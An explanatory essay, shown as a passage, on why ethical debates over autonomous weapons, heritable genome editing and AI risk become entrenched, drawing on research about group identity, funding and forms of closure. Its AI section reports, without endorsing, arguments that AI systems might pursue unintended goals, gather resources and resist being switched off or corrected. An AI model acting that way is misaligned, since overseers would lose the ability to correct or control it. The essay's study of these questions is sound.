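# Why ethical debates about new technologies get stuck, and what loosens them

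## The three debates and what makes a debate entrenched

New technologies raise ethical questions that technical facts alone cannot settle, such as who may use them, on whom, within what limits, and whether anyone should build them at all. Societies answer many of these questions within a few years. Other questions divide people into camps that are still making the same arguments a decade later, even though the technology has changed. This has happened in the debates over autonomous weapons, heritable genome editing and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

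There are five main explanations for why these debates get stuck: loyalty to a group, money and careers, the venue in which people argue, the reuse of old arguments, and reasonable disagreement. A remedy that fits one explanation can be useless under another. If people judge evidence by whether it suits their group, a better report will persuade almost nobody, though a messenger from inside the group might. If careful people differ because the evidence is thin and their values diverge, the sensible aim is a rule both sides can live with. The debate over genetically modified crops shows how easily people can pick the wrong remedy. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the conflict to a dispute over the political and economic organization of farming, and rejects the common descriptions of it as scientists against the public or facts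 against emotion. If that is right, more crop trials would settle very little.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some naval guns have shot down incoming missiles in roughly this way for decades, and few people object to them. The debate is about weapons that attack people, or vehicles with people inside, over a wide area or a long time, so that whoever launched them does not know whom they will strike. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones of this kind have already appeared in a few conflicts, though no widespread rollout has followed.

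One camp wants a ban on autonomous weapons, or at least binding international rules. It includes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, the UN Secretary-General António Guterres and a majority of governments. Nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The camp's core argument is that nobody can be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. If one kills a group of villagers, the commander could not have foreseen the target, the programmer wrote the code years before, and no court can punish a machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave this argument its standard form in 2007. Many in the camp add that leaving the decision to kill to a machine wrongs the person it kills, even when the attack is otherwise lawful.

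The opposing camp consists mainly of states that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), along with lawyers and engineers who share their view. They hold that existing law is enough because the law of armed conflict already requires attackers, whatever the weapon, to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. They also argue that machines do not panic, tire or take revenge, so a good enough machine might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s. Critics reply that this argument depends on future machines, and that the law requires judgments, such as whether harm is "excessive", that only a person can make and answer for. States have discussed the matter at the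 UN since 2014, and a conference in Geneva in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028.

### Heritable genome editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which dates from 2012, uses a short strand of RNA to guide an enzyme that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Doctors already use it to treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's own blood-forming cells. Patients don't pass these changes on to their children, and hardly anyone objects in principle. Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. The first known children with such edits were born in China in 2018, after an experiment by the scientist He Jiankui.

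Those who want a prohibition or a moratorium point out that an editing error would pass to descendants who never agreed to the risk. They also question whether embryo editing is needed. The 2020 Geneva Statement, whose signatories included the bioethicists Roberto Andorno and Françoise Baylis and the campaigner Marcy Darnovsky, stressed that editing an embryo cures no existing patient. It helps people have a genetically related child without a certain disease, and most couples at risk can already do that by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. Many opponents also expect medical uses to lead to a market in enhanced children, which wealthy parents would have access to first.

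Supporters of regulated use start from the couples whom embryo testing cannot help, such as two parents with the same recessive disease, whose children would all inherit it. They say that no child consents to the circumstances of its conception, so the lack of consent is not an objection to editing in particular. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, concluded in 2018 that heritable editing could be acceptable if it served the welfare of the future person and did not increase social injustice. Few in this camp think that anyone should proceed now. The two camps disagree over whether safety research and regulation could ever make the practice permissible, and therefore whether to prepare for it. The range of uses under study has also grown. In 2025 the geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues modeled the editing of many gene variants at once to lower the risk of common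 diseases. This looks to opponents like the slide toward enhancement that they had predicted.

### AI: extinction and present harms

Two disputes overlap in the AI debate. The first is about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent collapse. People who take this danger seriously argue that a system may acquire goals nobody intended, because developers train advanced systems instead of writing their behavior line by line. They add that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it controls more resources and nobody can switch it off, a point specialists call instrumental convergence. If such a system also outdid people at planning, persuasion and research, people could permanently lose the power to correct it. Skeptics reject one or more of these steps. They say that AI systems are tools without drives of their own, that people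 can turn them off, and that the rest is speculation.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it effectively zero. Field sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Respondents who thought that people overstate catastrophic risk also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that people can always turn them off, an outlook Field calls "AI as controllable tool". Those who expected AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe, an outlook Field calls "AI as uncontrollable agent". Asked on a scale of 1 to 5 whether people overstate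 catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. That contrast calls for caution, since safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample and most of them came from one fellowship program. The camps also agree more than their probability estimates suggest, since 77% of all respondents thought that technical researchers should concern themselves with catastrophic risks.

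The second debate is between the fields of AI ethics and AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes it as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding. AI ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that can already be documented, such as hiring software that disadvantages women. AI safety researchers try to anticipate dangers, such as loss of control, from capabilities that systems are still acquiring. Ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws money and lawmakers' attention away from people whom AI is hurting today, and makes the companies' products look more powerful than they are. Safety researchers answer that societies can recover from most harms but not from extinction, and that work to prevent it has to begin before the danger arrives. Two people could agree on the probability of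 catastrophe and still take opposite sides, because they disagree about which problems should take priority. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nevertheless found large areas of common concern, including transparency, reproducible research and weak governance.

### Signs of entrenchment

A debate is entrenched when its camps keep their positions for years even though they exchange arguments and new evidence appears. People in almost any long argument feel that the other side is not listening, so this definition is of little use without signs that an outsider can check.

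The clearest sign of an entrenched debate is stability. To check for it, researchers can survey the same people, or read statements from the same organizations, every several years and look for changes in their conclusions and reasons. A single survey cannot show this. Field's data, for example, show two clusters of belief in one year, but not whether the same people will still be in them five years later.

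A stricter test of entrenchment is whether opinions barely change after people consider the other side's arguments, since positions may stay stable merely because nobody has met the opposing case. This requires recording opinions before and after people read or discuss those arguments. The test should also measure partial movement, because a person who goes from 90% to 70% confidence has learned something, even if a yes-or-no question would miss it.

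One sign of an entrenched debate is that the two sides rarely cite or work with each other, which shows in reference lists, co-authorships, conference programs and grants. Of 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other field. This separation alone is weak evidence of entrenchment, because specialists in most subjects ignore neighboring fields. It is stronger evidence when the two groups make competing claims about the same decision, as AI ethics and AI safety do about regulation and funding.

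Finally, a debate may be entrenched if each camp gives the same reasons it gave ten years ago and the objections to those reasons are equally old. A camp may repeat an argument because it is right and nobody has answered it, so repetition is a sign of entrenchment only when the camp also leaves known objections unanswered.

A debate with all four signs is clearly entrenched, and one with a single sign probably is not. The three debates score differently, and nobody has good measurements for some of the signs.

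An ordinary disagreement lacks most of these signs. Two scientists who disagree about how often CRISPR cuts in the wrong place may settle the question with another year of data, and neither will lose conference invitations over the answer.

Public polarization differs from entrenchment because it involves whole populations, usually divided along party lines. The camps in the three debates are much smaller groups of researchers, campaigners, officials and companies, and they can hold fixed positions while most citizens have never thought about the question. Polarization and entrenchment can still reinforce each other. Feeney (2025), in *Polarizing Biotechnologies and a Polarized Public*, fears that genome editing will collide with existing political divisions, and that some forms of public engagement would make things worse.

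Diplomatic deadlock is the easiest kind of deadlock to mistake for entrenchment. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement even if every other delegation changes its mind. Governments can also sign a treaty for reasons of trade or alliance while their experts continue to disagree. Failure to agree on a text is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone's opinion has changed.

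### How controversies end

Closure is the end of a controversy. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, a chapter of Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific Controversies*, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp (1987) observed that the word blurs an important difference between controversies that end because someone has resolved the question and those that simply stop. He distinguished five senses of the word.

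A debate ends in sound argument closure when one position is correct and the reasons for it show that the alternatives are wrong. Geologists' long dispute over continental drift ended this way in the 1960s, when magnetic patterns on the ocean floor showed that the floor was spreading.

Consensus closure requires only that people come to agree, whether or not their reasons are good. The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. After two negative trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, the medical profession treated the question as settled, but Pauling objected that the trials had not reproduced the treatment.

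Procedural closure comes from a body with the authority to decide, such as a court, a legislature or a commission. American law on brain death is an example. By the 1960s ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors needed to know whether such a patient was dead. Henry Beecher, who chaired a Harvard committee on the question, separated the definition of death, which he left to philosophers and theologians, from the criteria for declaring it, which were a technical matter. *Defining Death Anew* credits this practical approach, not philosophical argument, with bringing the sides together. In 1981 a presidential commission proposed a statute under which a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Nearly all American states adopted it, according to the Institute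 of Medicine's *Public Moral Discourse* (1995), which attributes part of the commission's influence to the strength of its moral reasoning, so some people probably did change their minds.

Nowak (2025) writes in *When does life end?* that bioethicists still have no consensus on what death is after more than fifty years, and blames the conflicting interests that different groups of them represent. For four decades, though, hospitals have had a workable rule for determining death.

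Natural death closure happens when a controversy fades because people lose interest or the situation that prompted it ends. Psychiatrists argued bitterly over lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the frontal lobes, until the first effective antipsychotic drug reached American hospitals in 1954. Most then stopped performing the operation, and the argument faded.

In negotiation closure, the parties deliberately arrange a settlement that all can accept, though each thinks it falls short of the right answer. Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 is a nearly pure example. Opponents of embryo research kept the ban on deriving stem cells from embryos in Germany. Researchers gained permission to import cell lines created before January 1, 2002, a cutoff meant to keep German demand from leading anyone to destroy more embryos. Beauchamp based a policy for closing moral controversies on this fifth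 sense of closure, presumably because opponents need only agree on an arrangement and can keep their principles.

Theorists of argument use a stricter standard. Castro (2021), in *Argumentation and Persistent Disagreement*, counts a disagreement as resolved only if one party rationally persuades the other. Closure by sound argument usually meets that standard. A statute, a bargain or a loss of interest can end a controversy without persuading anyone, and the two sides may keep disagreeing for decades while obeying the same rule.

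### The five explanations

Any explanation of entrenchment has to apply to both camps. In *The controversy manual*, Brian Martin writes that commentators often explain their opponents' beliefs by psychology or vested interest but assume that their own side's beliefs need no explanation. Martin also warns that even-handed analysis tends to help the side with less scientific support, because readers assume that social influence discredits a claim. That risk remains in these three debates, but it is smaller because there is no settled scientific view on the main question.

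The group-identity explanation is that people accept or reject evidence according to whether it fits their group's view, because dissent would lower their standing among the people they depend on. The money-and-careers explanation is that the camps have separate funders, employers and conferences, which reward researchers for staying with their own camp's questions and give them little reason to work on the other's. The venue explanation is that each setting has rules on who speaks and what counts as an argument, so people repeat the points those rules allow and leave out the rest. The reused-arguments explanation is that each side brings stock arguments from earlier technologies and the other side already has stock replies, so neither examines what is new. The reasonable-disagreement explanation is that careful and honest people can weigh the same thin evidence differently, or rank the same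 values differently, for years without anyone making a mistake.

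## Explanation one: people defend the view of their group

The fullest version of the group-identity explanation comes from Dan Kahan, a Yale Law School professor who has spent years studying why Americans disagree about the facts behind climate change, nuclear power and gun control. He argues that people often understand enough science and use that understanding to stay in good standing with their own group. This differs from a common explanation, that the public understands too little science or thinks too quickly to use what it knows.

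### What a belief costs

Suppose a rancher's neighbors all think the danger of climate change is exaggerated. If she is wrong about the climate, her mistake does her no harm, because one person's votes, purchases and conversations are too small to change the weather or the policy. If she disagrees with her neighbors, she may lose their trust, their company and perhaps some of their business. A university lecturer whose friends all believe the opposite faces the same pressure to agree with them. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues argue in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that it makes sense for people like these to form the belief their group expects. Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for judging evidence by group loyalty.

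The process starts when a person's answer to a factual question becomes a sign of which group they belong to, whether by design or by accident. People can then learn their group's answer from their friends, without reading any science. They accept a study that supports that answer after a glance and search one that contradicts it for mistakes, usually without noticing that they treat the two differently, and people who are good at finding mistakes find more of them. The group ends up looking more unanimous than it otherwise would, so the next person with doubts has even more reason to keep quiet.

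People can reason this way without lying. When everyone does it, a society takes longer to agree on the dangers it faces. One person can't fix that by being more accurate, and the rancher who tries will still lose her friends.

Few technical questions reach the first step, in which people come to associate the possible answers with rival groups. Americans do not split into camps over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example. Kahan's account therefore predicts trouble only where this has happened, not on every hard question about a new technology.

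### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let Kahan study opinions as they formed. In 2006 most Americans had heard little or nothing about it, and those who had heard more tended to like it. Some pollsters and researchers concluded that support would grow as people learned more, but Kahan expected people to divide. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (*Nature Nanotechnology*, 2009) reports the test, and *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), a working paper by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, gives the details.

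The experiment's 1,862 American participants first answered a questionnaire that placed them on two scales of values. One ran from hierarchical, meaning comfortable with authority and fixed social roles, to egalitarian. The other ran from individualist to communitarian, meaning willing to limit personal choice for the good of society. Kahan's earlier work had found that hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss environmental dangers, since admitting them would justify restrictions on business, while egalitarian communitarians take such dangers seriously.

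About 1,500 participants read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated whether the benefits would outweigh the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores being more favorable.

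On average, the extra paragraphs made no difference, with a mean score of 2.66 without them and 2.65 with them. But they had opposite effects on two groups. Hierarchical individualists scored 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it, while egalitarian communitarians scored 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. The two groups had about the same opinion of the unfamiliar technology without the information, but differed by about a quarter of a point after reading the same two paragraphs.

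The effect is real but modest. Even after reading about the risks, the egalitarian communitarians were still slightly on the favorable side of the midpoint. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass, and the split between hierarchical and egalitarian participants was weak even by that standard. Only about 350 people received the information, so each of the four combinations of values had fewer than about a hundred of them. The experiment is better evidence that balanced information can fail to bring people together than it is of how large the split is.

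It also gave a good reason to doubt the pollsters' prediction. Participants who already knew something about nanotechnology were less worried than the others about mad cow disease, nuclear power, the internet and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology can't have reassured them about all of those. More likely, people who worry little about risk in general, often those with individualist values, also tend to read about new technology.

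### Are people with better reasoning skills more divided?

Kahan's account predicts that the people who reason best will be the most divided, because they use their reasoning to defend their group. Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2013 on 1,111 American adults and published the study in a journal in 2017.

Each participant saw a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients without the cream 107 got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, against about 84% of those who did not, so the cream seems to do harm. Most people conclude that it works because they look at the 223 instead of comparing the rates. The researchers chose the numbers so that both usual shortcuts, comparing 223 with 75 or 223 with 107, lead to the wrong answer. Other participants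 saw the same numbers presented as a study of cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime going down or up. For each topic, half the tables had their column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. On the skin cream problem, people who had scored higher on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better, whatever their politics. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. In a statistical model of the results, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favored their side than when it favored the other. For less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points.

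Kahan argues that the shortcut is tempting because it is quick. Highly numerate people who like the answer it gives stop there and get the problem wrong, like everyone else. If they dislike the answer, they keep working and find the error, which less numerate people with the same motive can't do. The result became famous because it implied that better scientific education might make political disagreements worse.

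The evidence for this finding was weaker than its fame suggests. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16. That estimate depended heavily on people with very high numeracy scores, who made up roughly a tenth of the sample and were spread over four versions of the problem.

Larger studies did not find this effect. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan, then repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people. Numeracy did not generally widen the political divide. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* ran the same analysis on new data and found a significant effect in one of the two gun-ban versions but not the other. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a large probability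 sample, the kind that best represents the American population, and five contentious issues. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the result suited their politics.

The simpler half of Kahan's finding has held up better. Stagnaro and colleagues still found that people read a table more accurately when its result agreed with their politics. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) found a similar bias among 746 Western Europeans who read data on immigration, but the highly numerate were no more divided than others. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also reports a bias toward people's existing attitudes, but its results on whether numeracy changes that bias are inconclusive. The bias does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Americans read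 tables on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well, even though the pandemic had bitterly divided the parties.

People do seem to be less critical of evidence that suits their side, at least on some topics, but the claim that intelligence makes this worse is probably false as a general rule. That is good news for anyone trying to loosen a stuck debate, because if Kahan's original account were right, the most capable members of each camp would be the hardest to persuade.

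### Loyalty or prior belief?

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a deeper objection in 2020, which applies even to the studies that worked. When Republicans and Democrats judge the same evidence differently, the cause could be group loyalty, but it could also be that they already believe different things, having read different newspapers and known different people. Someone who reads a thermometer at 45°C in January suspects the thermometer, whatever their group. In the same way, a person who already believes that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to double-check a table that shows the opposite.

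The experiments can't separate the two causes. Researchers assign the tables at random, so they can be confident about the effect of the table. But they can't randomly assign participants' politics, which come with a lifetime of beliefs. A study can therefore show exactly the pattern Kahan predicts even if nobody in it is trying to defend their group's view. The fifth explanation covers whether it is reasonable to judge evidence by one's prior beliefs.

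Stagnaro and colleagues measured people's prior beliefs and adjusted for them, and people still did better when the results suited their politics. This supports Kahan's view, though a questionnaire captures only part of what a person believes about gun control, and the beliefs it misses could still explain the difference.

A better response is to keep the evidence the same and change who presents it. Kahan did this in a second nanotechnology experiment in 2007, which *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes in full. The researchers invented several policy experts and gave each a photograph and a list of books that signaled their values. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *People Before Profit!* Around 800 people then read two short arguments, one for suspending nanotechnology development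 until scientists knew more about the risks and one for continuing it in the meantime. The researchers randomly assigned which expert made which argument.

When the egalitarian expert wanted to suspend nanotechnology development and the hierarchical expert wanted to continue, egalitarian and hierarchical readers moved further apart than readers who had seen the same arguments without any experts. When the experts swapped sides, egalitarian readers ended up with a more favorable view of nanotechnology than hierarchical readers. When both kinds of expert appeared on both sides, people still disagreed, but the difference between the two groups of readers almost vanished.

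Prior beliefs about nanotechnology can't explain this, since the arguments stayed the same and the speakers were assigned at random. But the experiment doesn't fully prove that people were protecting their standing. Someone who knows little about a subject might reasonably guess that an expert with similar values is more trustworthy, much as a patient might prefer a doctor recommended by a friend. The two readings differ on what people feel, but in practice both suggest that the choice of speaker can matter as much as the argument.

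### Is one side more rigid than the other?

Each side in a long debate tends to think the other is the closed-minded one. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether one political side is more rigid, and in 2025 Bowes, Clark and colleagues, who disagreed with one another, published a joint test of three hypotheses, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. The first hypothesis is that conservatives are more rigid than liberals. The second, which is close to Kahan's view, is that neither side is more rigid, because people everywhere want status and fear exclusion from their group. The third is that people at both political extremes are more rigid than moderates.

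The opponents first had to agree on what rigidity is. They listed 44 ways that researchers had measured it and struck out any that one of them considered flawed or biased toward one side. The only measure left was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. They then wrote matching pairs of political claims. In one pair, the first claim was that the US economy performs better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies perform better under Republican governors. Participants rated how accurate a claim was from 0 to 100, read a short piece of evidence supporting it, and rated it again. The difference between the two ratings showed how far their belief had changed. Across two studies, 6,181 Americans took part.

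The first and third hypotheses received only very weak and not entirely consistent support, and differences this small are close to what the second hypothesis predicts. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. In the combined data, a person one standard deviation more conservative than average (a common measure of how much people differ) moved about one point less, on a scale from −100 to 100. A person one standard deviation more extreme moved 1 to 1.5 points less. The former opponents agreed on these numbers and that the differences were small, but said that supporters of the first and second hypotheses could each still claim the results as a victory.

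The more useful result for entrenched debates is that most people shifted their views at all. On each claim, between 54% and 68% of participants rated it as more accurate after reading the evidence, and at most a quarter rated it as less accurate. This counts against the view that group loyalty makes people immune to information. But participants answered anonymously, so changing their minds carried little social risk, and on Kahan's account they should have found it easy. Some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Each person saw some claims that favored their side and some that didn't, and the main analysis pooled them, so the study provides little evidence about how people treat information that goes against their own side. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

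### Does this apply to experts?

The camps in the three debates are mostly professionals, whereas almost all of these experiments tested ordinary members of the public. Kahan's argument about the consequences of error and dissent applies only partly to professionals. A citizen's error about AI changes nothing, but an expert who is publicly wrong can lose a reputation, and an adviser's error can end up in a law. That should push experts toward accuracy. However, an expert's group is smaller and matters more to them. The same few hundred people may review a researcher's papers, hire the researcher's students and decide who speaks at conferences, so disagreeing with them can do the researcher much more harm than disagreeing with neighbors. Kahan and Rejeski suspect that the forces that divide the public can also lead policy advocates to adopt the positions that suit their values.

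The best evidence on professionals comes from a 2016 study by Kahan and other colleagues. They gave American judges, practicing lawyers, law students and members of the public problems in interpreting laws, with details that appealed to either liberal or conservative sympathies. The public and the students divided along the lines of their values, but the judges and lawyers mostly did not. On questions outside the law, such as the dangers of climate change, the judges were as divided as everyone else. Training in a shared method seems to protect people from dividing this way, but only where the method applies.

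The three debates mix questions of both kinds. Geneticists have agreed methods for counting how often an editing tool cuts in the wrong place, and the judges' example suggests that supporters and opponents of heritable editing could agree on the count. No profession has an agreed method for estimating whether a future AI would resist being switched off, or whether a machine's decision to kill wrongs the person it kills. A researcher in AI safety or AI ethics may be in the same position on these questions as a judge asked about the climate.

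Even so, agreement within a camp doesn't prove that its members are being loyal to it. People often join a camp because they already hold its views, as Kahan argued about people who read up on nanotechnology. Colleagues' opinions can also be evidence, and some forecasters in one project on AI risk treated their peers' changes of mind as evidence. To test whether the camps judge work by its origin, someone could give AI safety and AI ethics researchers the same paper and randomly vary which field it is attributed to. If researchers rated the paper higher when it was attributed to their own field, that would be much stronger evidence for the group-identity explanation than any survey of what the two fields believe.

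### Has AI become a party question?

Debate about AI could turn into a partisan fight, the most familiar kind of identity conflict, if Americans came to see worry about AI as a Democratic or Republican trait. The Pew Research Center has polled Americans on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. The gap between the parties closed as Democrats became more worried.

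The parties already differed on regulation. In another Pew question from 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. With a Republican president in office, many people were probably judging the government more than the technology. Neither question asked about extinction, and both came before the 2026 midterm campaign, during which groups for and against regulation spent heavily, so these figures can't rule out a more recent split. They do show that general worry about AI had not split along party lines by 2025, so party loyalty can't be the reason the AI camps formed. If a shared identity holds those camps together, it is more likely professional or intellectual.

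Genome editing could become polarized in the same way, even if the science doesn't change. *Polarizing Biotechnologies and a Polarized Public* warns that political conflict may depend more on what people believe editing can do than on what it can actually do.

### What should loosen a debate, if this is right

If group identity keeps a debate stuck, more information alone should not help much. Kahan (2017) argues in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that correct facts aren't enough unless people can accept them without seeming to betray their group.

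A messenger from the listener's own side should work better, such as a military lawyer who tells other military lawyers that the existing rules are not enough, or a safety researcher who tells colleagues that present harms deserve more of their funding. It should help even more if listeners see members of their own group on both sides of the question, as in the experiment with the invented experts. Contact between opponents should also work better when they share an identity that matters to them, such as a profession, because agreeing with the other person then no longer means leaving the group.

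Appealing to both sides at once is difficult. In a third nanotechnology experiment, Kahan and colleagues described the technology as a business opportunity in cleaning up the environment, hoping to appeal to both individualists and egalitarians, but this did not bring the two groups closer. Descriptions that stressed nanotechnology's power to protect people from frightening things, such as arsenic in drinking water, made participants more afraid of nanotechnology.

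Two results would count against this prediction. If opponents who share a profession talk at length, trust each other and still do not change their minds, group identity was probably not the obstacle. Loyalty is also weaker than Kahan's account requires if strangers from the other camp can change people's minds with arguments alone.

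## Explanation two: money and careers keep the camps apart

Money and careers could keep the camps apart even if nobody in them cared about belonging to a group. Suppose an analyst at a charity that campaigns against autonomous weapons comes to think that regulation would work better than a ban. She can keep this to herself, or say it and probably lose her job. If she leaves, the charity will advertise for someone who supports a ban, so it will make the same case in next year's reports.

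A debate can therefore stay stuck while the people in it change their minds at a normal rate, even if none of them is corrupt. Universities tolerate dissent better than campaign groups do, but changing sides can damage a career there too. A professor who has spent fifteen years on one line of research has students, a laboratory and a reputation that depend on it, and reviewers of the next grant application will look for a record in the subject.

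Money can keep the camps apart in three ways. Funders may pay people who already agree with them (selection). The money may change what people say or which questions they study (influence). Or each camp may have its own jobs, grants and conferences, so that its members rarely work with anyone from the other (segregation). The right remedy depends on which of these is happening. A ban on company funding would not change opinions that researchers held before they took the money, and disclosure rules would not get separate camps to work together.

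### Industry ties in research on modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops offer the best test of industry influence, because there are hundreds of comparable studies and we can easily tell which results the companies would like. Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, examined 672 papers on crops that make an insect-killing toxin from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Two of the researchers read only the titles and abstracts, without the names of authors or funders, and sorted the papers by whether the conclusions suited the companies. Separately, they recorded whether a GM crop company employed any author or paid for any of the work.

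Of the 579 papers for which a tie to a company could be confirmed or ruled out, 229 (40%) had one. Among papers with a tie, 54% reached conclusions that suited the companies, compared with 36% of the others.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of question. Some papers asked whether the crops control pests, and others whether pests will evolve resistance, which usually produces worse news for the companies. About half of the papers with a tie asked the first question, but only 30% of the others did. Guillemaud and colleagues attribute about 7 of the 18 percentage points to this choice. Another 12 points come from papers on the same question, where those with a tie were still more often favorable. (The two parts overlap slightly.)

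The 12 points look like influence, but they could have other causes. A company may prefer to leave its name off a disappointing paper, and academics may invite company scientists to sign an encouraging one, so that the result comes before the tie. Companies may also have supplied better crops for testing. The study did not cover effects on health or the environment. It counted only employment and declared funding as ties, so it missed consultants and patent holders. It also could not test the effect of money from opponents of GM crops, because the researchers found no paper with a financial tie to them.

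The 7 points may matter more than the 12 for entrenched debates. Two groups of honest researchers can form very different pictures of a technology if one group's funders want to know whether it works and the other's want to know how it will fail.

People on both sides of the crop debate also use funding to discredit their opponents. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, found that six of the twenty members of a US National Academies panel on GM crops had financial conflicts that its report did not disclose. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against GM crops. On the other side, *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* reports that only 14 of 35 studies often cited against GM food were free of conflicts, a lower share than among studies that support its safety. But of the other 21, 17 had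 not named a funder and only four had a known tie. The figure for the supportive studies comes from a researcher at ChileBio, an organization that GM crop companies fund. Three of the 35 studies came from the team of the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini, with money from a group critical of GM crops. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, the same team accuses its critics of hiding ties to biotechnology companies.

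### Who pays for research on AI

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' support for academic research with that of the tobacco industry, which paid for science partly to look responsible and partly to steer researchers away from the dangers of smoking. Using public information about computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, they could trace the funding of 33 who had published on AI ethics. Of these, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. When they also counted doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, the number rose to 32 (97%).

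The figures show that ties are common, but they are little evidence of influence. The share with direct funding was also 58% among all the AI professors whose funding was traceable, so there is no sign that companies singled out ethicists. The study also counts an internship many years ago as a tie. Most importantly, it did not compare the conclusions of professors who had taken the money with those of professors who had not, the kind of comparison that makes the crop study useful. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will drift toward the companies' view of fairness as a mathematical problem with a technical solution. They do not claim that the companies intend to bend research.

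Some of the companies' fiercest critics work outside this system. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper, founded an institute the next year with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others.

AI safety depends on fewer donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one of its grants, worth $36 million, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

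This selection is easy to see in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new AI safety projects, which opens with the sentence "The world is not ready for transformative AI." Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will not apply. This is not improper, since a donor who believes in a danger has good reason to look for people who want to reduce it. But after ten years of such grants, most people in the field will have started from the same premise, and outsiders may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Coefficient Giving has occasionally funded challenges to the premise, including a collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk.

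### The 2026 midterm elections

In the 2026 US midterm campaign, AI money also went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks did most of this spending.

Leading the Future, a political spending network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. By early December the network had spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates.

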